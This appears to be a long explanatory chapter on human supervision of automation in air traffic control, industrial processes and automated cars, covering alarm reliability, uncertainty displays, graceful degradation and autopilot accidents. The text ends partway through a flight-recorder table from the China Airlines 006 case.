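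When automation fails, controllers lack time more than anything else. Automation lets an air traffic control centre handle more aircraft, but denser traffic and faster, more complex systems leave less time to deal with a disturbance. Suppose a controller can handle 20 aircraft with an automated tool but only 12 by hand. If the tool fails while 20 aircraft are in the sector, even a fully aware and well-practised controller can't manage the traffic until eight of them have left. The centre therefore has to be able to reduce traffic quickly, or keep it at a level that controllers can manage without the tool.

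Controllers also need to know which function has failed and which information they can still trust. A complete loss of a display is obvious, but a display that shows a few wrong values may make them doubt the correct ones as well. They can't do this alone, and Shorrock and Straeter describe system control, the technical side that looks after the equipment, as a critical partner in managing disturbances. A backup system helps, but it can also fail, sometimes from the same cause as the main one.

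Shorrock and Straeter wanted designers to use the method before a system enters service, so that recovery becomes part of the design. They proposed checking its predictions against how well controllers recover in simulators or at work. Until someone has done this, the method is more useful for identifying what designers should ask about than for predicting how well a particular controller will cope.

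## Can the automation watch itself and call the human when needed?

People can't watch for rare abnormalities for long, so Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm system with sound signals has to do it for them. The system monitors continuously, and the operator does other work until an alarm sounds. Self-monitoring automation applies this idea to its own failures by checking its condition and outputs and reporting faults or low confidence to the human.

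In Hitchcock's cueing experiment, a perfectly reliable warning kept detections steady, which gives some reason for optimism. But no real alarm is always right, so the value of automated monitoring depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how its mistakes affect the person who responds.

### How a machine checks itself

Suppose a computer at a paper mill reads the weight of the sheet from a gauge and adjusts a valve in response. The simplest protection is a built-in self-check, in which the program tests whether the gauge is sending readings, whether they are physically possible, and whether each calculation finished on time. This catches a dead gauge but misses one that reads 3% too low, because every reading looks normal.

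A second gauge can expose the error. If the two readings differ by more than a set tolerance, something is wrong, though the computer can't determine which reading is correct. With three gauges, it can ignore the reading that disagrees with the other two and continue operating.

An external monitor is a separate device that checks the system from outside. Edwards and Lee's NASA review of air traffic research, *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, reproduces a list of safeguards that includes both internal self-checks and independent external monitors. It also gives an example where a self-check would probably not be enough. Software that predicts an aircraft's path needs to know the aircraft's weight. For one type of airliner, a 10% error in the weight shifts the predicted start of the descent by 3 miles, or 25 seconds. The software may have calculated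 perfectly from the wrong weight, but a monitor that compares the prediction with the aircraft's actual path could reveal the error.

Designers can also limit what the automation can do. If it can move the valve only a little at a time, a wrong command does less harm. Repeatedly reaching this limit is also a reason for the computer to alert the operator, even if it can't identify the cause.

Some tasks, such as finding the lane markings in a camera image, have no simple range of acceptable answers. For these tasks, the program can estimate how likely its output is to be correct. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs the program rates as 90% certain are correct.

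The last step is to alert the operator. Edwards and Lee describe systems that first try to fix a problem automatically and inform the operator if that fails. If the message is late, unclear or missing, the operator can't limit the damage. At the paper mill, a good message would identify the suspect gauge and show whether the computer is still moving the valve.

### Reporting a fault and reporting a limit

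A self-check that looks only for faults, such as a broken camera, will miss problems caused by the limits of the design. For example, it will report nothing when a car's camera is working perfectly but fog is becoming too thick for it.

Edwards and Lee give the example of an autopilot that may keep flying until it meets a situation its rules can't process, and then disconnect without warning. The pilots, who may not have known of any difficulty, suddenly have an aircraft that is probably uncontrollable. A warning that the autopilot was approaching its limit could have given them time to prepare. A controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so Bainbridge wanted automation to report unusual changes in the process as well.

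Early warnings are harder to get right, since the fog may clear before the car reaches it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe the same difficulty with alerts about other aircraft. The further ahead the system predicts, the less certain the flight paths and the less reliable the alert. A designer who wants to give people more time therefore has to accept more needless calls.

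### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a system has a fault in 1 of every 10,000 hours. Its monitor catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. Over a million hours, 100 hours have a fault, and the monitor sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy hours. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real.

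In general, if p is the share of hours with a fault, h the share of faults caught and f the share of healthy hours with a false alarm,

share of alarms that are real = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. Catching every fault instead of 99% would hardly change it, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy hours. The designer has to reduce the false alarms, and the easy way is to make the monitor less sensitive to small irregularities. But then it misses more faults. If we treat the monitor as a signal detector of the kind described earlier, with its ability to tell faults from normal operation held constant, the trade-off looks like this:

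| False alarms, share of healthy hours | Faults caught | Alarms that are real | Average time between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 99 hours |
| 0.1% | 94% | 9% | 914 hours |
| 0.01% | 82% | 45% | 5,480 hours |

Adding a second monitor can improve on this. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, and the operator is called only when both sound an alarm, the pair catches 98% of faults and about half of its alarms are real. This is the main statistical argument for an independent external monitor, but it fails if the same conditions cause both monitors to err.

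One alarm every 99 hours is little work, but a plant with 500 such monitors would produce an alarm about every 12 minutes, and a real one only about every 20 hours. An operator who investigated each alarm properly would have little time for anything else. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators, and recommended some automatic analysis of the alarms to direct operators to the right part of the plant.

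### False alarms and misses

People who hear many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults should mainly reduce reliance. But in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance.

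Two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, however, suggest that designers should prefer false alarms to misses. In each, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a display in the corner showed nearby aircraft. They had to pick out the aircraft that would come within three miles. An alert helped them, but it was right only about 75% of the time. It missed conflicts as often as it gave false alarms in the first experiment, and gave four false alarms for every miss in the second.

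Pilots with the second alert were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a sensitivity of 3.38, compared with 1.89), and they kept the cursor closer to the target in the joystick task. When that task was easy, they responded about a second more slowly, a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that joystick control improved because pilots relied on the alert. If an alert rarely misses a conflict, the pilot can ignore the traffic display while the alert is silent. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection, though slower responses may have given the pilots more time to see how a conflict developed.

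About half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting path, so roughly 70% of the second alert's warnings were real. We can learn little from this result about an alarm whose warnings are real 1 time in 100, and Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending the result to rare events.

Air traffic controllers work with alarms closer to that extreme. In Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts reviewed a set of short-term conflict alerts and judged practically all of them (313) to be false. One cause was poor alignment between the sensors that locate aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts reduced their situation awareness.

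However, controllers can dislike false alarms without neglecting real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves.

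An unanswered alarm doesn't prove neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. A controller may also have already solved the problem. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes alarms with no justification from nuisance alarms, which correctly follow the system's rules but continue because the system hasn't detected the controller's solution.

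### Alarms that state how likely a fault is

An operator can't tell a near-certain fault from a doubtful one if the alarm is only ever on or off. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which have several levels. For example, amber might mean that a fault is possible, and red that it is probable.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three versions with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. They could not inspect a container themselves, and had to decide from the alarm alone whether to repair it. All three systems raised 68 alerts and were equally good at detecting faults. The students knew how often each kind of alert was correct:

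| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With the graded systems, the students answered every red alert and made fewer needless repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Students with the three-stage system ignored 40 yellow warnings, about 12 of which would have been real. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the yellow warnings, where it did less harm but still led students to miss faults.

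Students largely treated the four-stage system's yellow warnings as if they were green, so Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that an on/off alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

Wickens and Colcombe also tested graded alerts and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, pilots controlled the cursor slightly worse with three alert levels than with two. These pilots could see the traffic, so the alert's level added less to what they could find out for themselves. The middle level also marked the hardest cases, where aircraft would pass at either three or four miles and the pilot still had to decide which.

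Graded alarms therefore seem most useful for directing effort when people can't check everything. They can't make up for a monitor that is poor at separating faults from normal operation, and designers should not assume that people will investigate lower-level alarms.

### Showing drivers the automation's uncertainty

A display can also show the automation's confidence continuously, so that drivers know when to pay more attention. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested this with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes, through intermittent fog, while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Half of them saw an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. At the end, in thick fog, a takeover request gave the driver 7 seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

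Drivers with the display took over more safely. At the closest point, they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly. They didn't begin to take over significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from being better prepared. Their trust in the car fell as the fog thickened, and they looked at the road more. The other drivers' trust didn't change, although they could have seen the fog through the windscreen.

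The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort, though not significantly more mental demand, and solved fewer tablet tasks even in clear weather. They disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat, and spent about 12% of their time before the take-over looking at it.

The experiment also made self-monitoring easy for the automation, because the heartbeat followed the fog exactly and peaked shortly before the only failure. The experiment shows what drivers might do with an accurate estimate of uncertainty, but not whether a car can produce one. Drivers would learn to ignore a heartbeat that rose in every patch of fog if the car rarely failed.

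Other driving studies mostly report benefits. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found that an uncertainty symbol gave drivers a larger safety margin when the automation failed and increased their trust in it. Kunze and colleagues report that in a study by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw uncertainty on a seven-bar scale took over faster, even though they looked away from the road for longer. Kunze and colleagues also cite aviation and military studies in which uncertainty information improved performance.

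An early alert may require less checking than a continuous display. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, gave 60 people simulated drives online, some with a preparatory alert before the request to take over. People felt better prepared with the alert and found switching tasks slightly easier, but feeling prepared in an online simulation is weak evidence that someone would drive safely.

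Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), the company's summary of an experiment in which drivers did everyday activities on a head-up display, warns that showing uncertainty alone may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the activity made drivers alternate between it and the road. Combining interruptions with the uncertainty display looked more promising, because drivers then also paused the activity more often on their own.

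### What a monitor can't detect

Someone has to decide in advance what a monitor should check. Edwards and Lee note that complex systems can fail in ways nobody identifies beforehand. A monitor may still detect such a failure by its effects, as when an aircraft leaves its predicted path, but only if it measures those effects.

A monitor can also have the same fault it is meant to detect. Suppose each of the paper mill's two gauges is wrong in 1 hour in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in about 1 hour in a million. But if 5% of the errors have a common cause, such as the same calibration mistake, both are wrong together in about 1 hour in 20,000. The two readings may then agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Using different kinds of sensor, or software written by separate teams, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both teams may work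 from the same mistaken specification.

An alarm may be silent because all is well or because it is broken. Bainbridge asked who would notice a broken alarm. She suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but the second alarm can fail as well. Engineers can have the monitor send a regular signal and set a separate alarm to sound when the signal stops. The signal shows that the monitor is running, but not that it would recognise a fault.

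Staff can check that a monitor still works by simulating a fault. Suppose a monitor breaks silently once in 100,000 hours. If staff test it every 1,000 hours, a failure will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action about 0.5% of the time. With a yearly test, this rises to about 4%. How safely an operator can take a long quiet period to mean that nothing is wrong therefore depends partly on a maintenance schedule the operator may never see.

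### Where the watching goes

A good automated monitor can do much of the continuous watching for the human supervisor when engineers understand the likely faults and the process leaves time to respond. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment could give more attention to the joystick because they didn't have to keep checking for missed conflicts. Some of the responsibility then passes to the people who design and test the monitor.

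The way the monitor calls the human also matters. Kunze's drivers had less work watching the road, but they had to watch a heartbeat display instead. People don't have to look for a sound, and Wickens and Colcombe's pilots detected conflicts more accurately with spoken alerts than with coloured ones. But when there were more false alarms, the spoken alerts seemed to disturb the joystick task slightly, so sound is less suitable for a monitor that calls often.

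The operator still has to judge whether an alarm is real, which is harder for someone who has stopped watching. Controllers in the radar study coped with false alerts because they were already following the traffic and could compare each alert with what they knew. An operator who leaves all the monitoring to the automation loses this independent check and must first work out what is happening, even though perhaps only 1 alarm in 100 is real.

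## What is graceful degradation, and how is it meant to help the operator?

Graceful degradation means that a faulty system carries on safely with reduced functions. This is meant to give an operator who has stopped watching time to work out what is happening. An alarm doesn't provide that time if the automation stops just as the alarm sounds. Engineers call a system brittle if it works normally up to some limit and then fails all at once.

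### A narrow and a wide meaning

Engineers often apply the term "graceful degradation" to a machine alone. In Shelton, Koopman and Nace's 2003 definition, quoted in Edwards and Lee's NASA review, the ideal machine is divided so that a failure in a non-critical part doesn't affect the critical ones. A radar display built this way might lose the labels that identify the aircraft but still show their positions.

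Edwards and Lee prefer a wider definition by Bertish and colleagues (2013). They take the system to include the machine, the people who work with it, and surroundings such as the traffic and the weather. The system degrades gracefully if it stays safe until demand falls to a level that its reduced capabilities can handle.

A machine can meet the narrow definition of graceful degradation while the wider system comes close to failing. *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* (Edwards and Lee, 2018) reports interviews with retired American air traffic controllers. One recalled a night of poor weather when maintenance staff took the radar out of service. He had to separate about 17 or 18 flights using only raw radar returns and beacon signals. He barely kept his mental picture of the traffic, and said: "If I had looked away at all, I would have lost that." The equipment had degraded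 gracefully, since it still showed the positions of the aircraft, but the controller had no capacity left and might not have coped with another problem.

The wider meaning therefore matters more to the operator. People who take over after long monitoring have to rebuild their understanding of the process, and their manual skills may be rusty. A gracefully degrading system is meant to keep doing part of the job in the meantime, so that they take over fewer functions at once and the amount of work can fall before they have to do the rest by hand.

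### The NASA framework

Edwards and Lee wrote their 2017 review with trajectory-based operations in mind. In this planned form of air traffic control, software works out each flight's path and timing in advance, and controllers mainly supervise. Edwards and Lee sorted the research into four parts: the causes of degradation, ways to identify it, ways to prevent it or limit its effects, and ways to recover from it.

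Degradation can be caused by the technology, the environment or the people. In 2007, a truck hit a pole that carried a phone line and cut off communications at the Memphis control centre, with about 200 aircraft in its airspace. The centre had no local emergency procedure for this, so the controllers used their own mobile phones. Even when all the equipment is working, a storm can block routes or an overloaded controller can make mistakes.

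Someone or something then has to identify the problem. Machines can do part of this by checking themselves, but Edwards and Lee found very little research on how to tell that a controller is close to his limit. Researchers studying recovery mostly assumed that controllers would restore safe operation, as they did in Memphis. Edwards and Lee doubt that this assumption will hold for trajectory-based operations, because the software will let controllers handle more aircraft than they could manage without it.

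For prevention, they reproduce a list by Bertish and colleagues. They count 18 measures, 14 of them concerned with the design and regulation of technology, although the table itself has 19 entries. Some measures, such as quality standards for new components, make faults less likely. Others limit what a fault can do:

- Redundancy provides spare parts that maintain the same level of performance, such as a second engine.
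- A backup may do the job less well, as when radar replaces the positions that aircraft broadcast themselves.
- Isolation separates components so that one failure doesn't cause another.
- A performance governor keeps the system operating below the level at which it becomes unsafe.

The list also includes procedures and training for the people who have to respond.

Not all of these measures make degradation graceful, so a designer could adopt many of them and still produce a brittle system. Quality standards don't change what happens after a fault. Redundancy prevents any loss of performance until the last spare fails, and then the system may stop at once. Backups and isolation come closest to graceful degradation, because they leave the operator with a reduced system that still works. But even a backup can cause trouble if it disagrees with other equipment. Edwards and Lee attribute the 2002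 mid-air collision near Überlingen in Germany partly to combining automation with conflicting methods of giving advice.

In a tightly coupled system, each part affects many others, so a fault can spread faster than people can understand it. Trajectory-based operations would tighten the coupling. Aircraft would fly to precise times with smaller safety margins, so one late departure could disturb many other flights.

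Some remedies therefore change the traffic instead of the technology. Controllers can line up aircraft at matching speeds and a set distance apart, so that the aircraft stay separated for a while even if nobody can send them instructions. In *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems*, Gariel (2010) proposed widening the distance between aircraft after a failure in communications, navigation or surveillance. The thesis presents algorithms for doing this when positions are uncertain, and maps of how difficult it would be to move a given traffic pattern into a safer arrangement. With wider spacing, fewer aircraft fit in the same airspace, so some have to leave or wait elsewhere.

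### What the controllers described

The 12 controllers Edwards and Lee interviewed were volunteers who had worked in California and had between 10 and 35 years of experience. For the first hour, they described problems from their own careers. For the second, they looked at a map of a sector, the block of airspace that a controller is responsible for, and imagined handling 20 aircraft there in four scenarios. In the first, everything was normal. In the second, the datalink that controllers use to send digital messages to pilots failed. In the third, a thunderstorm reaching up to 40,000 feet moved across the sector and blocked several routes. The fourth combined the storm with the datalink failure.

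The controllers saw a single problem as part of the job. They worried more about several at once, and said that small problems adding up affected them more often than a major failure such as a complete loss of radar. One had the impression that the combined effect grew exponentially. Others similarly said they could manage one problem but couldn't keep up with everything when more arrived.

The controllers said that the datalink would be inadequate in a thunderstorm, when they need to speak to pilots directly. The storm would therefore increase their workload and take away a tool that normally reduces it. Edwards and Lee call this functional failure, because the tool still operates but no longer serves its purpose. A self-check would find no fault, so nothing would prompt the control centre to reduce traffic.

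Controllers also found sudden problems harder than gradual ones. They could arrange the traffic in advance if they saw a storm coming, but when equipment failed without warning, they had to react while rebuilding their picture of the traffic. In both cases, they tried to gain time and space. They preferred to separate aircraft by altitude, which needs little further monitoring, and as a last resort they could have flights held on the ground.

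People can degrade gracefully too. A controller who notices that he is tired may leave larger gaps between aircraft, giving up some efficiency to stay safe. If he doesn't notice, a colleague at the next seat may. If neither does, performance is more likely to decline. Edwards and Lee sketch a "system envelope" in which the technology, the environment and the controller each have limits, and the room left in one depends on the state of the others. They stress that nobody has validated this model.

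The interviews give a reason to expect graceful degradation to help, since it is meant to turn a sudden failure into a gradual one. But neither the interviews nor the framework test whether the design works. The review organises earlier research, and the interviews record what 12 people remembered or imagined. Nobody compared how controllers fared with a gracefully degrading system and with a brittle one. The comparison with storms is also imperfect, because controllers can watch a storm approach, while critics of graceful degradation say that a gradual failure can hide the fault.

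### How long the degraded system has to last

An example with invented numbers illustrates the wider definition. Suppose a sector holds 30 aircraft when the automation works, a controller can handle 18 by hand, and 1.5 aircraft leave each minute. If the automation stops completely, the controller immediately has 12 aircraft too many. A gracefully degrading system would keep the aircraft apart, perhaps on less efficient routes, until 12 had left, which would take eight minutes.

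If neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic at once, this takes 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 minutes. If one aircraft still enters each minute, the number falls by only 0.5 a minute, and it takes 24 minutes. In general,

time needed = (aircraft present − aircraft manageable by hand) ÷ (aircraft leaving per minute − aircraft entering per minute)

If as many aircraft enter as leave, the number never falls, and no backup can last long enough.

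The design rule is that the degraded system must keep aircraft apart at least until traffic falls to a level the controller can handle by hand. Engineers can meet this rule with a longer-lasting backup, and managers can meet it by closing the sector faster or admitting fewer aircraft. Suppose the backup lasts only 5 minutes. Even if entry closes at once, the sector should then hold no more than 18 + 5 × 1.5 = 25.5 aircraft, or 25 in practice. The centre therefore has to give up 5 of the 12 extra aircraft that the automation made possible.

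Closing the sector also takes time. If the neighbouring sectors need 4 minutes to react, and until then as many aircraft enter as leave, the backup has to last 12 minutes instead of 8.

The controller's manual capacity isn't fixed either. One of the retired controllers said that 30 aircraft could be no problem on a fine day, while five could be more complex in bad weather with military activity nearby. Suppose a storm reduces the number that the controller can handle by hand from 18 to 12. It may also slow the flow out of the sector from 1.5 aircraft a minute to 1, because they have to fly round it. The times then change as follows:

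| Conditions | Aircraft that must leave | Net number leaving per minute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storm, entry closed | 12 | 1.5 | 8 minutes |
| No storm, one aircraft enters each minute | 12 | 0.5 | 24 minutes |
| Storm reduces manual capacity only, entry closed | 18 | 1.5 | 12 minutes |
| Storm slows the outflow only, entry closed | 12 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Storm does both, entry closed | 18 | 1 | 18 minutes |
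| Storm does both, one aircraft enters each minute | 18 | 0 | Never |

With entry closed, each effect of the storm adds 4 minutes on its own, but together they add 10. This is one way causes can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, as the controllers described. A backup that engineers had tested only in good weather might last 10 minutes and still run out too soon in a storm. Lack of practice could also reduce manual capacity, so a centre that seldom lets controllers work by hand needs a longer-lasting backup.

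The calculation assumes that the controller is ready to take over when the number reaches 18. To be ready, he has to spend the preceding minutes learning where the aircraft are and what they will do next. He can do this only if he knows from the start that the automation has failed.

Bertish and colleagues give a similar rule, that systems "must not cease operating under conditions that exceed human performance". To follow this literally, engineers would need either a backup for every traffic level the automation makes possible or a limit on traffic. Edwards and Lee suggest limiting the number of aircraft to what controllers can safely tolerate, giving them enough time to recover, and providing tools that detect degradation early.

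### Cars that stop by themselves

An automated car can reduce the demand without anyone's help by slowing down and stopping. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets the rules for this in cars that can keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. When the car reaches its limits, it signals to the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down and usually stopping in its lane. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the take-over request before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

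At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop. The car therefore has to drive safely for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the request. These 19 seconds correspond to the 8 minutes in the air traffic example.

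Ten seconds is ample for the average driver, who takes over in less than 3 seconds in experiments, though drivers in some experiments took far longer. The exception for severe failures matters more, because a car that loses the only camera that can see the lane can't safely drive another half a kilometre and may have to start braking at once. How gracefully a car degrades therefore depends on whether its spare sensors, steering and brakes still work after the fault.

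On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The secretary of the working party that prepared them expects them to come into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers will have to show that a system "poses no unreasonable risk" and monitor its performance continuously. The rules don't cover assisted systems, so they don't help drivers using Level 2 systems.

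Identical rules will come under two international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulations, lists one version as UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The final amendments before its adoption included changes to the requirements for fallback, the vehicle's response when it can't continue normally. The other version comes under an agreement that includes the United States and China. A draft amendment to that version, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

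"Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", and arguably a more accurate one. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one driving blind, but less safe than one parked on the hard shoulder. Under the wider definition of graceful degradation, the system also includes the drivers approaching from behind, and a stop that protects the car's passengers may endanger those drivers.

### Consulting the operator before a limit

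A take-over request usually comes when the automation can't go on much longer. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose involving the operator while the automation can still manage alone. Their proposal is for a future air traffic control system in which the automation keeps the aircraft apart, while the controller sets goals and coordinates with neighbouring sectors.

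In one example, two aircraft will pass too close to each other unless one of them turns. The most efficient solution is a slight turn to the right, but this would take the aircraft closer to the next sector than the rules allow. A controller could ask a colleague in the next sector for an exception, but the automation has no authority to do so. A left turn would follow the rules but make the flight longer.

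The process has four steps. The automation detects that it needs the controller, then determines whether, when and how to consult him. The controller considers the question and responds, and the automation carries out the solution.

The automation's question should match the level at which the controller is already working. If the question were only whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to study the conflict in detail before answering. Nylin and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than allowed, and telling the controller that the automation has detected no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller then only has to decide whether an exception is worth requesting.

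The timing of the question depends on when the automation needs the answer. Suppose it needs the answer by 12:10, and the controller should always have at least 2 minutes to think. The automation must then ask by 12:08. The controller can also set an earliest time, say 12:02, because a conflict predicted too far ahead may never happen. Between these times, the automation tracks the controller's eyes and his use of the system to find a moment when he isn't busy. If he is busy until 12:05, it can ask then, but if he is still busy at 12:08, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

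The controller can therefore ignore or miss a question without making the situation unsafe, and the only consequence is a longer flight. Nylin and colleagues point out that the question would be just another alarm without the decisions about whether and when to ask it. But they restrict the concept to situations that aren't critical and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems, so a controller may still have to take over suddenly.

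Nylin and colleagues argue that the controller would no longer need to monitor the automation to be ready to take over. This is true only if the automation recognises every situation that requires the controller. It also has to judge the controller's workload correctly, but physiological measures of workload are unreliable when applied to a new task. For example, a controller staring at one aircraft might be relaxed or struggling with a difficult problem.

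No one has yet tested the concept against such difficulties in practice. Nylin and colleagues worked through one scripted case in an air traffic simulator, where the aircraft moved as if an automated system had instructed them. No controllers tried the concept, so we don't know whether well-timed questions would reduce their workload or interrupt them more.

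## Should a failing system degrade gently or fail obviously?

A controller who has eight minutes before he must take over can use them only if he knows that the automation has failed. Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because graceful degradation can make failures harder to notice. Engineers used to compare people and machines in tables called Fitts lists, which counted graceful degradation as a human strength, but she argued that they should not try to give computers the same quality.

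She reasoned that a sudden breakdown is relatively easy to identify. An automatic controller, however, counteracts any change in the quantity it controls, so the readings stay normal while a fault grows, and the trend may not show until the fault is beyond control.

### How a controller hides a fault

An example with invented numbers shows what the operator loses. An automatic valve keeps the level in a tank constant. The plant draws 60 litres a minute from the tank, and the valve can supply up to 100. A leak starts, and its rate increases by 2 litres a minute every minute. The plant has to shut down once the tank has lost 100 litres.

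| Valve | Level starts to fall | 100 litres lost | Size of the leak by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 litres a minute | At once | After 10 minutes | 20 litres a minute |
| Automatic | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes | 60 litres a minute |

An operator who watches only the level has 10 minutes to act in both cases, but with the automatic valve he faces a leak three times as large. If he also gets a message when the valve supplies 10 litres a minute more than usual, he learns of the leak after 5 minutes and has 25 minutes left. The valve's compensation gains 20 minutes, but this helps only if the operator is told that the valve is compensating.

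Bainbridge's objection comes from aviation. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, complained that autopilots sometimes fail so "gracefully" that the crew doesn't notice until the aircraft is far outside its limits. In one of their examples, the autopilot of a Pan American Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft spiraled steeply down 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

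The other example is an Eastern Airlines L-1011 approaching Miami on a clear night in December 1972. A light that should have confirmed the landing gear was down did not come on, and the crew flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they examined the bulb. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was slowly descending. A chime sounded as the aircraft left its altitude, and a radar operator who saw the descent asked an ambiguous question, but neither alerted the crew to the descent, and they flew into the ground.

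Neither autopilot degraded gracefully in Edwards and Lee's sense, because both stopped controlling the aircraft altogether instead of continuing to do part of the job. Their failures were gentle only in that they were easy to miss. These accidents are therefore evidence against silent failure, but they provide little evidence about failure in steps.

### Norman's argument for feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed such accidents on poor feedback and argued that others were wrong to blame too much automation. Automation had become powerful enough to take over the routine work but could not handle every abnormality, and it gave the crew little sign of what it was doing. Norman found it understandable that designers neglected feedback, since the device works without it and their job seems finished.

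One of his cases is a fuel leak on a three-engine airliner in 1987. The flight engineer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin and, while he was gone, saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll, because fuel was pouring out of one wing and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance. The turned wheel was in front of both pilots, but neither noticed it until the engineer mentioned the tank.

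Norman then imagines a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably say that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would start looking for the cause. In both cases the captain has stopped flying, so Norman concludes that being out of the loop is not the decisive problem.

But people can fail silently too, as another of his cases shows. In 1979, the first officer of a commuter aircraft approaching Cape Cod told his captain that they were too low. The captain did not answer, which was normal for him, so the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. The aircraft crashed. United Airlines had earlier studied this danger in a simulator by having captains feign subtle incapacitation during an approach. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes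 to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

This supports Norman's claim that silence is dangerous with or without automation. It also weakens his comparison with the first officer, because a first officer is a good model for automation only if he talks.

### An autopilot that masked a growing problem

Norman's main example of an autopilot hiding a fault is China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, with 274 people on board. The outer engine on the right wing failed to regain thrust after a routine reduction, and later stopped. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct for uneven thrust, and could turn the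 wheel only about 23 degrees.

The American accident investigators reconstructed the next two minutes from the flight recorder in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
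| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

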